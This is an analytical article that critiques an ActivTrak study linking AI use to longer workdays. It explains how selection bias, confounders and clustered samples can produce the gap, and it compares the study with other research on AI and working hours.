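| 9.5 hours | 24 minutes shorter | 114 minutes |

ActivTrak's averages fit every row equally well. In the last row, AI saves its users 24 minutes a day, yet they still work far longer than everyone else. Gil contrasted the study with suggestions by Bill Gates and Jensen Huang that AI could one day shorten the working week, but a difference between groups can't refute those suggestions.

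Selection bias can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *The Experimental Ideal* compares 7,774 Americans who had spent a night in hospital in the past year with 90,049 who had not. On a scale from 1 (excellent health) to 5 (poor), the hospital group averaged 2.79 and the others 2.07. The obvious explanation for the hospital group's worse health is that people go to hospital because they are ill, although hospitals do make some people sicker.

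Even if we knew both parts of the equation, we still wouldn't know whether AI would affect non-users in the same way as users. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the effect on people who received a treatment and the effect on those who didn't as separate quantities. An employer deciding whether to buy AI licences for the rest of the staff needs to know the effect on non-users. ActivTrak's users may be a poor guide to that effect if they took up AI because it suited their jobs.

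One person's AI use may also change a colleague's day. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) lists the absence of such spillovers among its assumptions, which is doubtful in an office. If a salesman uses a chatbot to write longer proposals, a colleague who doesn't use AI may have to stay later to read them. Her longer day would narrow the gap between users and non-users, even though AI had lengthened both their days.

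Selection bias can distort comparisons among AI users as well as comparisons with non-users. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) covers treatments that add up several different things, as minutes in AI tools do, and proves that a difference in outcomes between neighbouring levels of such a treatment is the sum of an effect and selection bias. The same is true of a difference between people who reach the same level in different ways, such as two people who use AI for 30 minutes a day, one in a code editor and the other in a browser. So the shorter focus sessions of heavy users and the low switching rate of embedded users may both partly reflect selection bias.

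### A 60-minute gap without any effect

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 professionals who work 9.2-hour days and 1,000 support staff who work 7.2-hour days. Suppose also that AI has no effect on anyone's hours, but 75% of the professionals use it, compared with 25% of the support staff.

| | Professionals (9.2 hours) | Support staff (7.2 hours) | Average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 750 | 250 | 8.7 hours |
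| Non-users | 250 | 750 | 7.7 hours |

The users' average is (750 × 9.2 + 250 × 7.2) ÷ 1,000 = 8.7 hours, and the non-users' is (250 × 9.2 + 750 × 7.2) ÷ 1,000 = 7.7 hours. AI users work an hour longer on average, even though users and non-users work the same hours within each occupation. The difference is entirely due to selection bias. Occupation is a confounder, a third factor that affects both AI use and the length of the day.

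The size of such a gap depends on two things: how far apart the occupations' workdays are, and how unevenly the occupations are divided between users and non-users. In the example, professionals make up 75% of users and 25% of non-users, so the gap is

2 hours × (75% − 25%) = 1 hour.

With a two-hour difference between the workdays of professionals and support staff, occupation alone would produce a 90-minute gap between AI users and non-users if professionals made up 87.5% of users and 12.5% of non-users. The gap would be 48 minutes if they made up 70% of users and 30% of non-users. If the two occupations' workdays differed by only an hour, the gap would be 60 minutes even if every professional used AI and no support staff did.

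The study covered only knowledge workers, whose hours probably vary less by occupation than those in the example, so occupation alone may not be enough to explain the 90-minute figure. But it could combine with other differences between the groups. If workdays in the two occupations differed by an hour, with the same 75/25 split, occupation would contribute 30 minutes, and the part-time work among non-users imagined earlier would contribute 24. If the two simply added up, they would explain 54 minutes, more than the smallest gap ActivTrak reported.

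Economists met a similar problem when computers spread through offices. People who used a computer at work earned more, possibly because computers made them more productive. In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, DiNardo and Pischke found a pay gap in three large German surveys that was about as big as the American one. Using the same techniques, they also found large pay gaps for people who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils, and for people who worked sitting down. Using a pencil is unlikely to raise someone's pay, so that gap mostly reflected that people who already had well-paid jobs were more likely to use one. Likewise, the people who use ChatGPT may be those who already had long workdays.

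### Rival explanations

AI could directly lengthen the workday. People who finish a task early may take on another, as researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, observed at a technology company. People may also stay late to correct what a chatbot wrote.

Reverse causation would mean that long days lead people to use AI. An accountant who still has three reports to finish at 6 p.m. has more reason to try a chatbot than a colleague who has finished. A long day also gives people more time to pass the study's thresholds for AI use.

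Something else could also cause both AI use and longer workdays. Apart from occupation, the most likely confounders are seniority, employer and workload. A manager may work longer than her junior staff and get an AI licence before them. A consultancy may expect its staff to work late and use the latest software. These confounders and reverse causation all count as selection bias in the equation, because each would make users' workdays longer than non-users' even without AI.

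These explanations predict different patterns in the records:

| Explanation | Before people start using AI | After they start | Users and non-users with the same job and employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lengthens the day | Future users have ordinary days | Their days get longer, while other people's don't | Users have longer days |
| Long days lead people to AI | Future users already have long days | Little change, or shorter days if AI helps | Users have longer days |
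| Occupation, seniority or employer drives both | Future users already have long days | Little change | Similar days, if seniority is also the same |
| Workload drives both | Days get longer as the work piles up | Days get shorter when the busy period ends | Users have longer days while they are busy |

Workload is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from a real effect of AI because it changes over time. If an engineer joins an urgent project in June, starts using AI the same week and works an extra hour a day until August, her records will look much as they would if AI had lengthened her day. A company-wide introduction of AI would be a better test because the date wouldn't depend on how busy each engineer was. A day when a popular chatbot stopped working would also be a better test. If checking AI's output was keeping people at their desks, some of them should have gone home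 earlier that day.

A steady rise in working time from light to regular to heavy users could mean either that AI use lengthened work or that working longer led people to use AI more. The published figures may not show such a rise. If the after-hours shares are percentages of the workday span, heavy users appear to have had the shortest days of any AI group. But Sugue reports that the lab counted weekday after-hours work as productive screen time outside scheduled hours, so the shares could plausibly be percentages of productive time instead. In that case, heavy users could have had the longest days.

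### What better comparisons would add

The simplest improvement would be to compare users with non-users in the same role and average the differences across roles. In the example of the professionals and support staff, this would reduce the gap from 60 minutes to zero. The lab narrowed the range of roles somewhat by studying only knowledge workers, but that category includes both an investment banker and a part-time payroll clerk.

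Narrower job titles would help more, though they still would not account for differences in seniority and workload. The lab would also have to be careful about adjusting for things that AI use may itself change. If AI leads people to take on more projects and those projects lengthen their days, comparing only people with the same number of projects would hide part of AI's effect on work time.

Comparing people within the same company would be especially useful for ActivTrak's data because it would remove differences in company culture and most of the differences in how employers set up the software, such as when passive time ends, which schedule applies and which time zone the account uses. But the sample has few people per company. If it had about 180 heavy users, as the lab's mid-2026 data suggest, at most 180 of the 467 companies could have had one, and the rest would add nothing to a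 comparison between heavy users and their colleagues.

Following people over time would remove everything about them that stays the same, whether or not the lab had measured it. Suppose that people who took up AI on 1 July had averaged 8.8 hours a day before then and averaged 8.9 afterwards. Over the same months, people who never took it up went from 7.6 hours to 7.5, perhaps because of summer holidays. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

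(8.9 − 8.8) − (7.5 − 7.6) = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes.

Simply comparing the two groups for July to September would have given a gap of 84 minutes. The 12-minute estimate is right only if the first group's days would otherwise have changed as the second group's did. That would not be true of the engineer with the urgent project.

Older research on computers shows how much existing differences between groups can matter. Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz (1999), in *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection*, used records that followed workers and linked them to their firms. Computer users earned 15% to 20% more than non-users, but they had already been better paid before the new technology arrived. The return to using a computer was about 2%. If the 90-minute gap in workdays shrank by the same proportion, it would be 9 to 12 minutes. Pay and hours are different, so there is no particular reason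 to expect the same proportion, but a drop of that size would not be unusual.

A stricter comparison doesn't always eliminate a gap. *Which Workers Gain Upon Adopting a Computer?* (Zoghi and Pabilonia, 2006) used Canadian data and controlled for lasting differences between workers and between workplaces. Within a year of adopting a computer, the average worker still earned 3.6% more than someone who had never used one. Some of ActivTrak's gap could also remain under a stricter comparison.

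Only random assignment would control for every confounder at once. If an employer allocated its AI licences by lottery, the employees with and without licences would have similar jobs, workloads and habits on average, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that selection bias would then be zero. Without random assignment, the bias has no upper limit in principle.

Sugue, Gil and Tech Times UK do not report that the lab adjusted the averages, compared people within companies or followed the same people before and after they took up AI. The role comparisons that Sugue describes cover application switching and time in core applications, not the length of the workday. Yet the lab seems well equipped for such analyses. It had job titles for part of the sample, knew who worked for which employer, and had almost six months of records, during which some people must have started using AI.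 Altemus had also already followed people over time for the mid-2026 analysis.

### Margins of error

ActivTrak's averages also have some random error, because a different sample of companies and workers would have produced slightly different averages. None of the three accounts gives a margin of error for any of the differences.

With 9,140 people, one might expect the margins to be tiny. But people in the same company resemble each other. They share opening hours, deadlines and managers, so the twentieth employee from one company adds less information than the first employee from another. The usual correction divides the number of people by

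1 + (people per company − 1) × within-company correlation.

The correlation is the share of the variation in workdays that comes from differences between companies. ActivTrak hasn't published it, but 0.1 is a reasonable value for illustration. With 9,140 ÷ 467 = 19.6 people per company, the divisor is 1 + 18.6 × 0.1 = 2.86, so the sample gives as much information about the average workday as roughly 3,200 unrelated people would. The margin of error is about 70% larger than it would be for 9,140 unrelated people.

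Unequal company sizes would reduce the effective sample further. If ten companies had supplied 500 people each and the other 457 about nine each, the same correlation would reduce the sample to the equivalent of about 320 people. Six months of data don't solve this problem, because 128 days from one person mainly improve the measurement of that person, even though the lab may have recorded more than a million workdays in total.

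The correction applies to the overall average, and its effect on the gap between AI users and non-users depends on how users are spread across companies. If some companies consist almost entirely of AI users and others have hardly any, the gap includes differences between the companies themselves, but these largely cancel out if every company has a similar mix.

The difference in workdays would be well outside the range of chance even in a bad case. If there were 180 heavy users, clustered at about 20 to a company, with a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, the margin of error for their average would be about 22 minutes either way, compared with 13 if the users were independent of one another. The 48-minute difference is more than twice the larger margin. For application switching, where chance was already a possible explanation, the same clustering would raise the standard error from about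 0.07 switches an hour to about 0.13, nearly as much as the difference between the groups.

However, a small margin of error is not evidence against selection bias. The hospital survey included almost 98,000 people, and the difference in health it found was far too large to be sampling error, but advising patients to stay at home would still have been a mistake. If ActivTrak repeated its comparison with a million workers, it would know the gap to within a minute or so but be no closer to knowing how much of it AI had caused.

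### Whether AI use "contributes to longer workdays"

Gabriela Mauch's statement that AI use "contributes to longer workdays" is more modest than many of the headlines. It would be true even if AI added five minutes to its users' days and selection bias accounted for the other 85 minutes of the difference. But it would be false unless AI lengthened the day at least slightly, and the comparison can't establish that, because the same averages could come from a workforce in which AI shortened the day.

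She made the same claim about application switching and focus, where the evidence is even weaker. She was more cautious in the first half of her sentence, which says that AI "may help employees complete tasks faster". That caution is right because the study didn't time any tasks.

Mauch attributed the claim to "our research", which could include the before-and-after comparison in the lab's March report. If she was relying on that comparison, the October study adds little support for her claim.

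Her explanation to Bloomberg, which Gil quotes, was that in a productivity-driven economy "if we get some, we want more". AI could plausibly lengthen the day this way, if employers or workers fill the time it saves with more work. But it is equally plausible that working longer days leads people to use AI more, and the averages don't favour either explanation.

ActivTrak was more careful in the description attached to its release page, where it promised to show how AI usage "relates to" workday length, switching and focus. Mauch could accurately have said that AI users have longer recorded workdays and that the lab doesn't yet know why.

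### What the comparison is good for

The gap still matters. ActivTrak recorded what thousands of people did on their computers instead of asking them to remember it. The records cover 467 employers, so one company's unusual habits are less likely to explain the result, and they cover a long enough period that a single busy week would have little effect. Few independent researchers have access to records like these.

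The after-hours figure may be the most useful part. The lab counted productive screen time on weekdays, so the heavy users' 18 extra minutes are probably mostly recorded activity, unlike the 90 minutes of span. The weekend rule is less helpful. According to Sugue, the lab counted weekend work as after-hours only if it came to less than two hours, because a longer period might be part of someone's normal schedule. Someone who spent five hours on a report on Saturday would therefore add nothing to the total.

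The gap would be worth knowing about even if selection bias explained all of it, because it would mean that AI is used mostly by people who already have the longest days. An employer hoping to relieve overworked staff might be pleased, while one who wanted everyone to have the same tools might ask why people with shorter days weren't using them. It would also be a reason to be cautious about judging an AI product by comparing its users with everyone else, as vendors do when they report that their users get more done.

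### Longer days and output

Even if AI did lengthen the workday, an employer couldn't tell from that alone whether it made people more or less productive, because output depends on both the hours people work and how much they produce in each hour. The table uses invented rates and treats the whole span as working time.

| | Hours | Output per hour | Output per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-user | 7.6 | 10 | 76 |
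| AI user, same speed | 9.1 | 10 | 91 |
| AI user, 30% faster | 9.1 | 13 | 118 |
| AI user, 20% slower | 9.1 | 8 | 73 |

ActivTrak would record the same workday figures for all three AI users. Yet the second produces more than 1.5 times as much as the non-user, while the third produces slightly less than the non-user despite working 90 minutes longer. The longer days are therefore not evidence that AI users have become less efficient, as Wilkins supposed, or proof that they achieve more.

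Even productive time and the length of the workday can move in different directions, as they did for hybrid workers in ActivTrak's annual report. Across the whole workforce, ActivTrak reported that productive hours rose 5% while workdays got shorter.

"Productive hours" measure time rather than output, and AI makes them a less reliable guide to how much people get done. If a chatbot helps someone finish a three-hour report in one hour and she goes home early, her productive time falls by two hours although she has done the same work. If she instead spends those two hours rewriting a report that was already good enough, her productive time stays the same, and the software cannot detect that she gained nothing from the extra work.

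## What studies with other designs found

ActivTrak's *State of the Workplace* (2025), which uses records from January 2022 to December 2024, put the gap between AI users and non-users at 8 minutes, compared with 90 minutes in the October 2026 study. ActivTrak's own data don't support the conclusion that this difference means AI is lengthening the workday more each year.

### Why 8 and 90 minutes are not a trend

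ActivTrak wrote that the gap "has narrowed from 60+ mins to 8 mins", presumably between 2022 and 2024. Over those three years, the share of employees using AI tools roughly doubled, from about 28% to 58%. The gap was later 48 to 90 minutes.

The spread of AI could have narrowed the gap even if it had no effect on anyone's hours. Suppose that the first 28 AI users in a workforce of 100 work an hour longer than everyone else, and that 30 people with ordinary hours then start using AI. The users' average lead over the remaining non-users becomes

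(28 × 60 + 30 × 0) ÷ 58 = 29 minutes.

The gap halves even though nobody's day has changed. Something else must explain the rest of the fall to 8 minutes. The workday shortened by 36 minutes overall in the same period, which could explain it if the longest days shrank most.

The October gap would be far more than 8 minutes even with all AI users counted together, as they were in 2025. ActivTrak used the same definition of the workday in both annual reports and in its current product, so a change in definition probably doesn't explain the larger gap.

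Most of the increase seems to come from the non-users. In the 2025 report the average workday was 8 hours 44 minutes. If 58% of those workers used AI and their days were 8 minutes longer, the averages for the two groups follow:

| | 2025 report | October 2026 study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 8 h 47 min | 8 h 24 min to 9 h 6 min | 23 minutes shorter to 19 minutes longer |
| Non-users | 8 h 39 min | 7 h 36 min | 63 minutes shorter |

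Even at the widest gap, longer days for AI users account for only 19 of the 82 extra minutes. The other 63 come from non-users, whose days were much shorter than before. AI is unlikely to have cut an hour from the workdays of people who don't use it, so the lab probably studied a different kind of non-user, perhaps because it restricted the sample to knowledge workers.

The 17-minute lead in productive time that AI users had in the lab's much larger mid-2026 analysis doesn't fit a rising trend either.

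### The same people before and after AI

For its March 2026 report, the lab compared the activity of 10,584 people at 376 companies in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. This design should be better than comparing users with non-users. ActivTrak reported that time spent rose in every category of work it measured, by between 27% and 346%. Time spent on email rose 104%, on chat and messaging 145%, and on business management software 94%.

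These increases are too large to take at face value. If time in every category rises by at least 27%, so does the total. Someone with the 2025 average of 6 hours 36 minutes of productive time would then have at least 8 hours 23 minutes. The average workday that year spanned 8 hours 44 minutes, which would leave at most 21 minutes for lunch and everything else. Adopters could have started from a much lower level, but that would mean they were already unusual or the lab had incomplete records of their earlier work.

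ActivTrak also listed collaboration time as up only 5%, which doesn't fit its own range of 27% to 346%. It counts both meeting software and chat as collaboration. If chat rose 145% and meetings stayed the same, chat must have made up just 3.4% of collaboration time before adoption. If meeting software was one of the categories that rose by at least 27%, an overall rise of 5% is impossible. The lab probably didn't calculate all the figures the same way.

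Someone who joined the company 60 days before first using AI has 60 days of records before that date and up to 180 after it. If the lab added up hours over each period, her time in every category could triple. Joining about 38 days into the first period would be enough to produce a 27% rise. The same would happen with a long-serving employee whose company had just installed the software.

Daily averages would remove most of this error, but some would remain because a new employee may spend her first weeks in training and receive little email until colleagues know her.

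The lab may have required complete records. Its subset is only about 6% of the 163,638 people in the main sample, although 80% of employees used AI by 2025, so it must have excluded most AI users for some reason. Missing days would also raise every category by about the same percentage, so they could explain the 27% at the bottom of the range but not the gap between 27% and 346%.

A category can also grow because the software starts to recognise work that people were already doing. Employers who are new to the product may take months to classify their applications. If a company classifies its planning software in May, the lab would count time spent in it as "undefined" in April and as business management afterwards. If a manager replaces phone calls with chat messages, the software starts to record conversations it used to miss. Changes like these would affect some categories much more than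 others, as in ActivTrak's results, without making anyone's day longer.

A promotion may bring someone a team to manage, an AI licence and far more email in the same month. Email, chat and business management software are the categories one would expect a promotion to increase. Altemus, who manages the lab, wrote that "high-performing employees clearly lead the way", which suggests that many adopters' jobs were already growing.

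The lab may have calculated each person's percentage change and then averaged the results. This method exaggerates growth, because time in a category can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit. Suppose half of a group go from 20 minutes of email a day to 40, and the other half go from 40 to 20. The first half are up 100% and the second half are down 50%, so the average change is a 25% rise, although total time hasn't changed. Categories that people hardly used beforehand could show enormous increases.

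It is unclear how much each of these contributed. A comparison group would have helped control for most of them. The lab could have matched each adopter with a colleague who was hired at about the same time and hadn't yet used AI, then subtracted the colleague's growth. ActivTrak published no such comparison for the categories. It published one for focused time, which fell 9% among AI users, or 23 minutes a day according to ActivTrak, and hardly changed among non-users. This drop is far smaller than any of the increases, and the comparison may not follow the same people, since many joined the user group during the period.

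ActivTrak also didn't report whether the 10,584 people's workdays got longer. That figure would have been more relevant to the October study than any of the categories. In the main sample, the average workday shrank by 9 minutes between 2023 and 2025.

Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, attributed the increases to AI adoption. She added that workers had given up deep-thinking time to fit in the extra tasks, citing a 9% drop in the length of focus sessions. But that drop was measured across the whole workforce, including people who didn't use AI.

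### The same people over three quarters

The lab's mid-2026 analysis followed the same 120,620 employees throughout. Farris wrote in Fortune that 27% of them used AI mainly to look things up and summarise, and 14% to draft content and complete routine tasks. Of those who adopted AI, 82% kept using it.

Because the same people appear in every quarter, new hires can't distort the results. The lab could also have checked whether people's days changed when their AI use did. The figures Farris gave, however, are averages for different groups of people, although she wrote that productivity and work health rise "as employees move" from little AI use to regular use, which sounds like the result of such a check. Her main outcome was the share of people with healthy workloads, not hours.

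### Studies of hours worked

The best evidence on total hours comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. The latest round, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, so the researchers didn't have to rely on self-reported hours.

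They then compared how hours had changed among chatbot users and similar non-users since before ChatGPT came out. The difference was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction, or about 9 minutes of a 7.6-hour day. Even people who used chatbots every day, or reported large benefits from them, showed no change in hours.

ActivTrak's October study has no such comparison over time. The Danish study's main weakness is its measure of hours, which comes from a register that the Danish tax authorities compile. If employers report contracted or paid hours there, a salaried lawyer's unpaid evening work won't appear. The study therefore provides strong evidence against a large change in paid hours, but weaker evidence about late emails and unpaid overtime. The records also end in December 2024, so they are of limited use for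 judging the AI tools of 2026.

An American study based on time diaries, which can capture unpaid work, reached a very different result. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. Its main sample has 124,385 respondents from 2004 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, working time rose more in occupations with high exposure to AI. The increase was 3.75 hours a week larger in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking than in one a quarter of the way up, or 45 minutes a day over a five-day week.

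That is close to the smallest gap in ActivTrak's study, but the diaries don't show who used AI. The researchers measured exposure by having a language model compare each occupation's tasks with the text of AI patents, so a management analyst counts as highly exposed even if she has never used a chatbot.

The estimate is also implausibly large for an effect of ChatGPT use. The data end about a year after ChatGPT's release. Even if half the workers in the more exposed occupations used it by then and nobody in the less exposed ones did, each user would have had to work 7.5 more hours a week to produce a difference of 3.75 hours. Other changes in 2023 that affected office and manual jobs differently, such as new rules on working from home, could explain part of the difference.

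The sample also includes unemployed people with a recent occupation, so average working time can rise because more people have jobs. Jiang and colleagues looked at employment separately and concluded that the longer hours were unlikely to be the result of staff cuts that left the remaining workers with more tasks.

Over the full two decades, the same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. About half of those extra hours remained when the researchers compared workers within the same occupation as its exposure changed. So at least half of the extra hours reflected which occupations people were in. The same problem makes ActivTrak's gap hard to interpret.

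Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI can lengthen the workday by making work easier for employers to monitor. Among occupations that people could do remotely, those with greater exposure to AI monitoring technology had larger increases in hours when the pandemic sent people home in 2020. Everyone in ActivTrak's sample is monitored, so the gap between AI users and non-users may not reflect this effect.

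### Time spent on particular tasks

Of these studies, only *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025) assigned access to AI at random. It covered 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery decided who got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the programs they already used for email, meetings and documents. The researchers used software records to measure the results, much as ActivTrak does.

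Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by an average of 1.3 hours, or about 15 minutes a working day. The 1.3-hour average includes people who had access but rarely used Copilot. The estimated reduction for regular users was 3.6 hours, assuming access made no difference to the rest. Time in meetings and in Word didn't change detectably.

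Email outside regular hours also fell, by 18 minutes a week for everyone with access to Copilot and 50 minutes for regular users. ActivTrak, by contrast, found that heavy AI users did 18 more minutes of after-hours work a day. The trial covered only email, so Copilot users could have done other work in the evening, but their evening email fell when AI was the only difference between the groups.

The trial differs more sharply from ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison, which found that time spent on email doubled after people took up AI. In the trial, it fell by 11%. The tools were different, and a chatbot in a separate tab may save less time on email than an assistant built into the inbox, but that seems unlikely to explain a doubling. More likely, ActivTrak's adopters were getting busier anyway or their earlier records were incomplete. Random assignment would make either problem affect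 both groups in the trial about equally.

The results on focus also point in opposite directions. Workers with Copilot gained 1.4 hours a week of "concentration time", meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes without email during the regular workday. The gain partly follows from the definition, because people who open their email less have more time without it. They may have spent some of those blocks switching between other programs.

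Dillon and colleagues didn't measure total working time, so the trial can't show whether anyone worked fewer hours. Workers could have spent the hour or so they saved on email on other work or on breaks. Most of their colleagues didn't have Copilot, so the trial also can't show what happens when a whole company changes how it works. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, published a companion report on the experiment, but random assignment leaves less room for a company's interests to affect the result than a comparison of people who chose to use a product.

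Experiments on single tasks give more varied results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI made programmers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, and a field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used it. These results are for time per task, not hours worked.

### Time people believe they saved

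Lazer and colleagues surveyed Americans between 21 June and 11 August 2026, so their data on people's own estimates are the most recent. Their respondents included 20,275 workers, 9,065 of whom use AI for work at least monthly. The researchers asked how much time AI saves but not how many hours people work. They recruited respondents online without random sampling and weighted the answers to match the population, but weighting can't correct for everything that makes people join survey panels.

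Education may also be a confounder. In the survey, monthly use of AI for work was far more common among people with a graduate degree (74%) than among high school graduates (30%).

It also provides some support for the idea that employers fill the time AI saves with more work. Among people who say almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66% say their employer has expected more work since it became available, compared with 25% of those who say only a few people use it. But this difference could also arise because demanding employers are quicker to introduce AI.

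Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. They asked about specific tasks instead of overall savings, which may reduce guessing. People who had used AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about 17 minutes of a 7.6-hour day. About half reported little or no change.

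Their data also show that people with longer hours are more likely to use AI. Each additional ten hours of work a week raised the chance of using it by 2.3 percentage points, even among people with similar occupations, incomes and education. That tendency can be turned into a gap between users and non-users. If weekly hours have a standard deviation of ten, and half of workers use AI, the gap is

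0.0023 × 10² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.92 hours a week,

or 11 minutes a day. Selection of this kind is therefore real but fairly small in the Korean data. If it were no stronger in ActivTrak's sample, differences in occupation, seniority and employer would have to account for much more of the 48 to 90 minutes, or AI would have to have some effect.

### What people do with the saved time

Workers who save time on tasks but don't work fewer hours must be spending that time on something else. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent it on other job tasks. An earlier version of the study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated the average saving at 3%, or about 14 minutes of a 7.6-hour day, which someone could easily fill without leaving work earlier.

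Suh and Oh, by contrast, infer that workers took most of the saving as leisure on the job, because people in their survey who saved more time didn't produce more (the correlation was 0.008). Their measure of working time leaves out breaks and idle time, so it can fall even if someone still arrives at nine and leaves at five. The Danish and Korean studies differ on how workers use the time they save, but in both cases ActivTrak's software would record the same workday span as before.

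Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work in person two days a week and conducted more than 40 interviews. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a Harvard Business Review article, they reported that people worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread work over more of the day, often without being asked.

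Their observations show how AI could lengthen a workday. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers then spent time correcting it. People sent prompts during lunch or in the evening because typing a line to a chatbot hardly felt like work. In ActivTrak's records, a prompt at lunch would shorten a break without changing the span. An evening prompt on a work computer would lengthen the span, as a late email does.

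The researchers didn't measure hours or compare the company with a similar one without AI. Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for Berkeley's Haas School of Business, that they had begun without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work, which makes it less likely that they saw only what they were looking for. But a technology company whose staff were enthusiastic about AI is a likely place to find people taking on extra projects, and the study can't show how common this is elsewhere.

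### A company that wanted twice the output

The most detailed evidence on newer tools comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting. The officer and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, including logs of when each person used the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code.

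One study of developers at a company compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI. It accounted for general trends using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with experience. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

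The records also suggest that workdays got longer. The daily span of a developer's recorded activity grew by about 40 minutes, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues caution that these figures overstate the change in hours worked. For example, an AI agent that finishes a job after its user has gone home could leave a late entry in the log.

Of the independent results, this one best supports Gabriela Mauch's claim that AI use contributes to longer workdays. Its measure of span is similar to ActivTrak's, the tools are recent, and the researchers followed the same people over time. However, the company had told its engineers to double their output and gave them unlimited access to AI. The pressure to meet that target could have lengthened their days even if AI alone would not have.

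The study also shows how misleading a comparison like ActivTrak's can be. Early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more than other developers before they used AI. The researchers therefore never compared the output of adopters and non-adopters directly, although this is how ActivTrak compared workdays in October.

### Where the results agree and conflict

The table converts the main results to minutes per working day, using a five-day week and, for percentages, a 7.6-hour day.

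| Study | Period of data | What it measured | Result per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 2004–2023 | Hours worked, by occupation's exposure to AI | 45 minutes longer after ChatGPT |
| Dillon and colleagues | September 2023–October 2024 | Time in particular programs | 15 minutes less email |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | To December 2024 | Officially recorded hours | No change, to within 9 minutes |
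| Suh and Oh | May–June 2025 | Time people believe they saved | 17 minutes saved |
| Ranganathan and Ye | April–December 2025 | Observed and described habits | Work in more hours of the day, amount not measured |
| He and colleagues | January 2024–April 2026 | Output and span of recorded activity | Span 40 minutes longer |
| Lazer and colleagues | June–August 2026 | Time people believe they saved | 12 minutes or more saved, for a third of workers |

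Some of the findings seem to conflict only because the studies measured different things. For example, a worker can save 17 minutes on her tasks, spend them on other work and keep the same official hours. If she also sends a prompt after dinner, her recorded span gets longer, and her day is consistent with the Korean, Danish and Berkeley findings.

The conflict between the Danish and American studies of hours is harder to resolve. The American study's increase of 3.75 hours is more than 10% of the 35.2 hours a week its respondents averaged, while the Danish study rules out effects above 2%. Some of the difference could be due to unpaid work missing from the Danish register, or to American workers' weaker bargaining power, since Jiang and colleagues found larger increases where workers had less of it. But the Danish researchers, unlike the American ones, knew who used AI, so their estimate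 is better evidence of how chatbots affected their users' hours in those years.

No study that estimates an effect on hours or on the span of the workday supports a figure as high as 90 minutes. The two that found an increase estimated it at 40 to 45 minutes, and both have features that probably make their estimates too large.

The evidence may also be out of date. The randomised trial and the Danish records both end in 2024, before most office workers had AI agents that could carry out long tasks on their own. A six-month trial may also be too short for the effects to appear. At the software company, a developer's output rose 12% at first and doubled only after about nine months of use. If working hours respond as slowly, even a well-designed study of people's first months with AI could miss most of the change.
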